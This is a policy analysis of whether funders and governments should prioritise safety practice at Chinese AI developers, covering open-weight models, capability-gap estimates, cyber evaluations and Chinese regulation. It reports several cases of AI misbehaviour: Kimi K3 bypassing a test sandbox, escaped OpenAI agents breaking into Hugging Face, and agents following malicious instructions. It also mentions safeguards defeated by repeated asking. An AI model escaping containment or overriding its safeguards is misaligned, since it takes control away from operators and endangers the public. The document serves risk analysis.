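# How much priority to give to raising safety practice at Chinese AI developers

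## Chinese AI developers, safety practice and the choice facing funders and governments

Chinese AI developers are the companies and state-backed laboratories in China that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, that are close to the most capable in the world. Like their American rivals, the best of these models now raise worries that they could help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act outside their operators' control. Since about 2018 a small number of Western foundations, researchers and officials have tried to influence how Chinese developers handle these dangers, mostly through expert meetings and research contacts. Their money, staff and political capital are limited, and whatever they put into this work cannot also go into safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or into keeping advanced chips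 out of Chinese data centres. People who agree about the dangers still disagree about how to divide these resources.

### The developers and their open models

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering and that anyone could download. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, a startup from Tsinghua University formerly called Zhipu, makes GLM. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and SenseTime also train large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, trains its own InternLM models and runs a dedicated safety research programme.

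Two releases in the summer of 2026 led outsiders to take this group more seriously. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported. A leaderboard position and early excitement are weak evidence of parity, and analysts still measure the capability gap (the time by which Chinese models trail the world's best) in months, but a model can be dangerous without being the best.

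GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models private. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can't do any of this with copies that others have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, adds that others can fine-tune an open model (train it further on new examples) until its built-in safeguards no longer work.

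A safeguard trained into an open model gives less protection than the same safeguard in a closed one, because users can remove it. For anyone hoping to improve safety from outside, the developer practices that keep their value are testing for dangerous abilities before publishing and deciding whether to publish at all.

Open release also has benefits, including for safety. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July 2026 break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Open weights also let a foreign institute test a Chinese model without asking its maker. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, researchers said, the model bypassed the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant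 to contain it. The Chinese government has so far let the releases go ahead, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials judged the risk of letting anyone download GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or the earlier DeepSeek V4 to be tolerable.

### What frontier safety practice consists of

Frontier safety practice is what a developer does about severe risks from its most capable models. It starts with testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw, coach a novice through making a pathogen, or deceive its testers. The developer then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its output, and decides whether and how to release it. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China* (2026), the newsletter of Concordia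 AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The developer also has to protect the model's parameters from theft. Some developers publish thresholds, which commit them in advance to particular precautions if a test shows a dangerous capability. Safety practice also includes the number and standing of the staff who do this work.

Most of what Chinese developers do under the name of safety falls outside that definition. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the state uses it for content control as well as for accidents. Since 2023, generative AI companies in China have had to pass security assessments and file their algorithms with regulators. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese labs face so many compliance duties that they do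 not add much voluntary testing for frontier risks. He said their testing is "nowhere near" the level of American labs, which have few legal duties and had focused on that kind of testing. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. A funder who counts all Chinese "safety" activity will overestimate how much of it addresses catastrophic risk.

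### The tools on offer

Engagement comes in several forms that cost different amounts and can fail in different ways.

A track-two dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from rival countries. The best-known example on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought scientists together in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that became independent of the safety research organisation FAR.AI in 2025, describes the series as its flagship in *Our mission*. Diplomats call a meeting track 1.5 when some officials attend in a private capacity. Track one, or official dialogue, means talks between governments, such as the dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up in May 2026.

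In a shared evaluation, parties in two countries run a safety test together, in parallel, or separately by an agreed method. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. The British institute has run its own tests on Kimi K3. These are separate national tests, but they would become a shared evaluation if the two bodies agreed on one procedure and compared results.

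In technical exchange, researchers or developers in different countries share safety methods, tools, results or staff. A modest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI alongside people from British and American universities and from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Exchange can go further than co-writing, up to handing over working test code, and deeper exchange carries a greater risk of leaking useful capabilities.

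The same resources could instead go to compute controls or to work on the leading developers. That work includes research, outside scrutiny and regulation aimed at the companies with the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A typical example is the *AI Safety Fund*, which pays for independent research and third-party tests of frontier models. It was set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of those companies, and is partly funded by foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

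Compute controls are legal limits on the sale or remote use of advanced AI chips and of the equipment that makes them. The MATCH Act, a US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in 2026, aims to get allied countries to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. But Trump has also announced that certain chips could be sold to China, according to an account of the May summit from Fudan University in Shanghai.

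### Who is deciding

Philanthropic funders can contribute grants, researchers can contribute working years, and governments can contribute staff time and bargaining power. Dialogue may be worth more effort from some of them, but probably not from all three.

Funders' options depend more on the law than on the merits of each grant. China's Overseas NGO Law of 2016 requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of public-security authorities. Funding a Western group that meets Chinese scientists is straightforward, but a large grant to an independent Chinese safety organisation may be impossible.

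A researcher with fluent Mandarin and contacts in Beijing can do things that money can't quickly buy, while one who has neither will probably do more good on a technical problem at home. Long stays in China can also make it harder for a researcher to get a US security clearance.

Only governments can ban chip sales or open official talks, and using one of these tools can affect the other. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls can change its calculation. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was cold to the Biden administration's first push for talks on AI safety, partly because it was unhappy about export controls,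 though it later came round. Export controls may therefore give a government leverage or make talks harder, and it has to judge which. A foundation that funds a scientists' meeting cannot use export controls as leverage.

### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Philanthropists often compare causes on three measures. Importance is how much harm would disappear if the problem went away. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets already, which determines how large a proportional increase one more dollar makes. Multiplied together, they give the marginal effect, the risk reduction that the next unit of money or effort buys:

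marginal effect = (harm removed by a full solution) × (share solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra unit)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose perfect safety at the leading developers would remove 20 points of risk and perfect safety at Chinese developers would remove 5. Suppose also that work on the leading developers receives $1 billion a year, work on Chinese developers receives $10 million, and a 1% increase in either budget solves 0.1% of that problem. Another $1 million would increase the first budget by 0.1% and remove 0.002 points of risk. The same sum would increase the second budget by 10% and remove 0.05 points, 25 times as much, although the second problem is only a quarter as large.

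If China work is 25 times less tractable, because most of the money cannot legally reach the people who would use it, the advantage disappears. Most of the serious disagreement about China work is over how much less tractable it is.

The total amount of risk that passes through China is therefore a weaker guide to priority than people think. The importance of Chinese developers' safety practice is easy to establish. As Carnegie Endowment (2026) put it before the May summit, a model built in Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, just like one built in San Francisco. Funders and governments need to know what difference the next grant, hire or meeting would make. If Chinese regulators were going to require a test anyway, the dialogue that recommended the test deserves no credit for the requirement. A field may also be neglected for good reason, because earlier entrants could not get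 access.

### The 80,000 Hours case

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, argued early for giving this work priority. Its 2018 guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, called for 10 to 20 people to build real expertise on China and global risks. It argued against mass outreach in China because a badly translated first message sticks for years and a blacklisting by the authorities is close to irreversible. It also said that the need was for a good understanding of China "rather than funding", which is a difficulty for anyone who now wants to solve the problem with grants.

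80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* gives the fuller argument. Reducing extreme risk from AI benefits everyone, so each country and company has reason to leave the work to others, and racing makes this worse because competitors cut corners to be first. Coordination between China and the US could help, but relations are strained, so it will not happen unless people work at it. Growing interest among Chinese scientists and officials suggests that this work can make at least some progress. It is also neglected. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and fewer than 100 of them on China–West coordination. Even if coordination fails, people who know China can use that knowledge in other work.

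According to the profile, a person on this path can have a large effect only if four things hold: they are well placed when the key decisions come, they have the judgement to push the right way, AI turns out to carry very large stakes, and the coordination problem can be solved but won't solve itself. The profile considers it "somewhat unlikely" that all four will hold and expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It still recommends the path because the rare successes could be enormous.

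The profile also gives serious attention to possible harms. One person acting alone can damage the field for everyone. Someone who joins a Chinese AI company to make it safer might only speed up its AI development, and someone who helps broker a useful compromise might make it easier to abuse the same technology. The profile offers questions to ask about these risks but no rule for weighing them. The organisation labels the whole profile a "shallow investigation", which is fair. The headcount is one guess multiplied by another, and the step from "few people" to "high marginal impact" assumes "all else equal", which doesn't hold given the legal barriers in China.

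Parts of the profile are out of date. Its figure of about 100 people is from 2021. It still names Google Brain and Facebook AI Research among the leading labs, though Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023. It cites version 2.0 of the Chinese governance framework, which version 3.0 replaced in September 2026. More importantly, its argument rests on coordination between racing countries, and there is now a second reason to care about safety practice at Chinese developers: anyone can download near-frontier Chinese models. That reason would hold even if nobody were racing.

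### What people spend now

The biggest documented spender is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The large grants it names go to Western groups: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It names no grant for work with China and gives no figure for such work. That may change, as Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, and ChinaTalk expected it to fund more US–China work on AI.

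The grants that can be traced to engagement are tiny by comparison. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Redwood grant alone is over 150 times those two grants combined. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*, an entry in a third-party grants database, shows that Coefficient Giving has also supported the forum. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient also gave $300,000 in 2024 to a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, for international cooperation on AI risk in general. These figures are minimums, since no public total exists for what Western foundations and governments spend on dialogue, shared testing and exchange with China.

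China has little private money for AI safety, and a lot of public money that nobody can separate into safety and other spending. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year and concludes that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". That philanthropy estimate seems inconsistent with Coefficient's billion, though part of the difference is probably that Coefficient counts a multi-year grant in the year it commits the money. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the US, and most of it went to causes the state already approves of, mainly health and education. After the Overseas NGO Law, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. Even the China AI Safety and Development Association,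 which describes itself as China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own.

The remaining possible source of funding is the state. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has 41.86 billion yuan, about $6.15 billion, for its research fund in 2026, CGTN (2026) reported, but the announcement does not give a separate figure for AI safety. Some of this money goes to related work: NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* called for research on explainable and generalisable AI, which partly overlaps with safety research. The Chinese government's spending on catastrophic risk from AI is not public, nor is what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba spend on their own safety teams.

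Chinese research output on frontier safety, which is easier to measure than funding, has grown. Concordia AI found 57 Chinese papers on the subject in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The research groups are mostly at universities, so the field's growth is supported by salaries and state grants that Western funders don't pay and can't easily add to.

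## How much of the global risk passes through Chinese developers

Even perfect safety work in China could remove only the risk that Chinese developers cause or could prevent. The size of that risk depends first on how capable their models are, and several organisations have compared their capabilities with those of the best closed American models.

### The capability gap

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and late May 2026. That gap is also an estimate of how far Chinese models trail, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, slightly below the 151.6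 scored by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6.

For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled results. It used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

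Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low, for two reasons. Open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their makers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also sometimes don't release their most capable models, so those models aren't scored.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave two Chinese models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On simulated attacks against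 whole networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it warns that cyber results can't be extended to other abilities.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released six months earlier overall, and with one released four months earlier on cyber. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave a longer cyber lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). AISI used different tasks, so the gap may have widened over the summer, but these two results don't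 prove it. AISI had cautioned that its July result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview (Anthropic) and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) made in April.

The gap is roughly four to seven months, and on unfamiliar tests it is probably near the top of that range or beyond it.

### Whether a follower's safety practice matters

People draw opposite conclusions from a gap of this size.

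According to the follower argument, a new danger appears first in the most capable model, so the company that built it has to deal with the danger first. If that company fails, the harm happens before any Chinese developer has a comparable model. If it succeeds, the company, its regulators and the makers of vulnerable software have some months to learn and prepare, so the problem is familiar and some vulnerabilities are fixed by the time a Chinese developer catches up. On this view, money for safety should go to the leading developers.

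According to the release argument, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards apply only to their own models. Some months after those models gain a capability, anyone can download another developer's model that has much the same capability without those safeguards. AISI calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On this view, the leader's precautions delay the risk, and the world's exposure after that depends on whether the follower publishes its model.

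The ability to attack a small network from start to finish went from closed models to a downloadable one in under four months. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first access to full compromise, which it estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI tested Mythos Preview on it in April 2026. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete a simulation of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since published the weights.

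Kimi K3 showed a much weaker version of the ability. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, and the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

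So far the follower argument looks good, because the danger appeared first at the leading developers and defenders had a few months' notice before a weaker form became public. But an attacker can try more than once. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. A success rate taken from ten attempts is very uncertain, and real failures would alert a competent defender, but many organisations don't have one.

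The closed companies' precautions do not reduce this risk. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models that are best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but anyone can use Kimi K3 without registering. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

Notice also helps defenders less than it seems to. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In such cases the fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and users are exposed until the update arrives.

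Copying also complicates the follower argument. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a practice called distillation. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Z.ai did this, the leading developers could lengthen the gap by making their models harder to copy, which would be another reason to spend money on the leaders.

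The release argument is stronger for misuse, because misuse can happen at any time after publication and more attackers get the tool each month. The follower argument is stronger for a disaster that happens as soon as someone builds a sufficiently capable system, because a leading developer will probably be the first to build one.

### The CNAS assessment

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do and pay less attention to how far they trail American ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the assessment in June 2026 with funding from Coefficient Giving. The report presents the same hacking scores in two charts. One shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones, and the other shows how far Chinese models have advanced towards dangerous abilities.

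Remler drew on public benchmarks, the developers' own documentation, threat reports and reported uses, and he acknowledges that independent evaluations of Chinese models are scarce. Some of his most striking figures come from old models. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. His figure that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions comes from CAISI tests reported in 2025. The assessment is also inconsistent about which seven developers it covers, since the summary lists Baidu where the analysis has ByteDance. Remler's forecast that Chinese systems could become able to meaningfully speed up skilled attackers during 2026 has held up fairly well, as Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack a month after he made it.

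Safety practice can't prevent most of the harm described in the CNAS assessment, which includes the Chinese military using commercial models, censorship and propaganda, and foreign economies coming to depend on Chinese software. Better dangerous-capability tests at Alibaba wouldn't stop the army from using Qwen. The harm relevant to this decision is what the assessment calls "proxy empowerment", in which other states, criminals or terrorists use open Chinese models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The assessment leaves uncontrolled autonomous behaviour mostly to other researchers. It is therefore decent evidence that misuse of downloadable Chinese models is a real danger, but it offers little help in judging how much of all catastrophic risk comes from that misuse.

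### What Chinese developers could change

Chinese developers can add to catastrophic risk through four channels, and their own safety practice has very different power over each.

#### Misuse of downloadable models

A developer has most of its influence over this risk before it publishes an open model, because users can then remove the safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. The developer's options before publication are to keep dangerous skills out of the model during training, delay the release, or keep the weights private.

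Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is about 7–12% of a window of four to seven months. That is enough time to fix some of the flaws the model can find, but not enough to change what attackers will have next year.

Another problem with restraint by a single developer is that attackers can use a competitor's model instead. If Moonshot had never published Kimi K3, an attacker could have used GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and then GLM-5.3 within a couple of months. Restraint by all the leading Chinese developers would achieve far more, because Western open models would not immediately replace theirs. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index in August 2025, when Alibaba had already published a model that scored 145.8.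 Influence over one company is therefore worth much less than influence over a rule or norm that covers five or six of them.

Restraint also has a downside, because defenders use these models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his argument with a critic's reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

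Biological misuse could kill far more people than hacking, but the evidence on it is much thinner. Remler points out that the most rigorous studies of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon leave out Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but not how much it would help someone make a weapon. The best measurements of Chinese models are in cybersecurity, but a good part of the catastrophic risk is probably elsewhere.

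#### Loss of control over a developer's own systems

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. A developer has more power over this risk than over any other, because it can decide without anyone else's cooperation what its models may do inside the company, who monitors them and how secure their sandbox is.

The follower argument is strongest here, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did involve OpenAI's agents. But even if one developer avoids a catastrophe, the next can still cause one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it first builds some dangerous kind of system, and that a follower with weaker practice has a 20% chance when it builds the same thing months later. There is a 90% chance that the leader causes no catastrophe, so the follower adds 0.9 × 20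 = 18 percentage points of risk, compared with the leader's 10.

The follower remains important unless its 20% risk falls a long way. Lessons from the leader could lower it, as could stronger models that help contain the damage. If they cut it to 5%, the follower adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk, or about a third of it. Halving the leader's risk to 5% would then raise the follower's share to nearly half, even with the follower's own risk unchanged. So as the leading developers reduce their risk, practice in China accounts for a larger share of what remains.

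#### Pressure on rivals to hurry

A strong Chinese model can make Western developers and governments less careful. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 appeared while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which raised safety and national security concerns. That timing makes it easy to argue that caution gives China time to catch up. GLM-5.2 also cost about half as much to run as its American rivals, which adds commercial pressure. The White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, so companies with closed models can complain of unequal treatment. This evidence doesn't prove that any company released a model sooner because of a Chinese one.

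Better safety practice in China would do little to reduce this competitive pressure, which comes from how good and cheap the models are. It could help slightly if outsiders could verify that Chinese developers test their models and sometimes delay them, because it would then be harder to claim that competitors will never wait.

#### A Chinese developer taking the lead

If a Chinese company had the most capable model in the world, the follower argument would no longer apply to it, and its safety practice would matter as much as OpenAI's or Anthropic's does now. This looks unlikely in the next few years. Remler cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's if the US exported no advanced chips. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually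 widening". Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies but can't by itself put the follower ahead.

This could change if the leading developers paused for longer than the gap, because Chinese developers would have time to catch up. Even then, good practice at a leading Chinese company might not be enough. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party, so the government could override a company's decisions about a model it considered strategically important.

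### A range for the share

This section estimates the share of all catastrophic AI risk over roughly the next five years that Chinese developers could remove if they all matched the best frontier safety practice anywhere and were cautious about publishing weights. Nobody has measured this share, so the table gives illustrative judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Channel | Share of all catastrophic AI risk | Part that better practice in China could remove | Result |
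|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of downloadable models | 8–20% | 25–50% | 2–10% |
| Loss of control over own systems | 5–20% | 40–60% | 2–12% |
| Pressure on rivals | 5–10% | 0–20% | 0–2% |
| Taking the lead | 2–8% | 25–50% | 0.5–4% |
| Total | 20–58% | | 4.5–28% |

The range for misuse is wide because Chinese developers determine how capable the models that anyone can download are, but closed models can also be misused and making a pathogen still takes laboratory skill. For loss of control, the low figure assumes that followers learn a lot from the leaders, and the high figure assumes that they learn less. Chinese developers may also add a lot of risk by putting pressure on their rivals, but better safety practice would barely change that.

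Between a fifth and somewhat over half of the risk passes through Chinese developers in some way, and better practice there could remove perhaps 5% to 30% of the total. Taking the middle of each range gives about 14%. That is well short of what comparable improvements at the leading developers would probably remove, but it is large enough to matter. A funder would be wrong to ignore China because its models are a few months behind, or to spend half the budget there because Kimi K3 is capable.

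A few things would change the estimate a lot. A careful test of how much Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 helps a novice with real laboratory work would probably matter most, in either direction. The misuse figure should rise if open models matched the April jump in exploit-building within a few months, and fall if they came to lag by more than a year. An equally capable open model from a Western company would also lower it, since attackers could use that model instead of the Chinese ones. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, most of the misuse risk would go away, and the remaining risk would depend mainly on how well the companies control their own systems.

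The speed of progress at the leading developers could matter more than any of these factors. If their models soon do most of the work of building better models, a six-month lag might become a very large gap in ability. Most of the loss-of-control risk would then arise at the leading developers, before anyone in China had built a comparable system.

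## What has changed safety practice at Chinese developers so far

Removing 5% to 30% of catastrophic AI risk would require every Chinese developer to match the best safety practice in the world. They are a long way from that, though their practice has changed since 2024. Funders need to know what caused the changes. Possible causes are Chinese regulators, paying customers, imitation of what Western companies and institutes publish, and direct contact with foreign researchers and officials.

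### Promises and published tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at the summit, and two other Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later.

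By autumn 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Compliance elsewhere was patchy, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The list includes companies from outside the United States, among them Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai has since published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, but publishing them doesn't commit it to anything.

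Chinese companies have also signed domestic commitments. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the state think tank CAICT, released a set that closely follows the Seoul text. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) reissued the commitments with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this second version. In February 2026 thirteen companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents.

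Outsiders can best check such promises by looking at what the companies publish about their own models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

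The 3.6% figure understates how much safety testing Chinese developers do. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tests its largest model carefully and then publishes ten smaller versions scores badly. Companies may also keep results private. DeepSeek's public documentation says that the company runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but doesn't tie them to particular releases. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

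SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results from dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Those tests are the core of frontier safety practice, and after two years of commitments no Chinese company had published a full set of results. Unlike the previous SemiAnalysis finding, this one doesn't depend on how one counts versions.

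### Guidance and binding rules

The main official document on frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee called TC260 writes it under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, and has published a new version every September since 2024.

Its treatment of loss of control has become more concrete each year. In 2024 the committee wrote that it couldn't rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern in that version about the misuse of open models. Version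 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, covers more immediate behaviour, in which models take permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Kimi K3 had got out of a British test environment, so the committee had recent cases to draw on.

Version 3.0 is guidance and imposes no duties that depend on how capable a model is, according to SemiAnalysis. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The legal changes in 2025 were also modest. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, and *AI Safety in China #23* reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

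Companies obey quickly when a rule binds them. In the summer of 2026 Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline until it could work out how to comply with new regulations on AI services that imitate people. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that ByteDance soon did the same with its chatbot, Doubao. These regulations have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they led both companies to withdraw product features within about a week of each other. By contrast, the Seoul signatories had gone more than a year without publishing any thresholds.

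Regulators are now starting to address frontier risks, mostly through rules on agents. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

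Events inside China explain a good part of the change in safety practice. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly among Chinese users early in 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the industry ministry, the national cyber emergency team and the Ministry of State Security each issued warnings about it. The security ministry's guide, known as the "safe lobster farming manual", passed a million views on one social network. The agencies were worried about leaked data, malicious plugins and known software flaws. Drafting a standard on those problems gave officials a reason to also write rules on agents escaping control.

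Chinese leaders have also started to talk about the subject. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies Xi's July 2026 speech as his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically, but cautions that the speech doesn't establish that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI the way safety researchers do.

### State-backed testers

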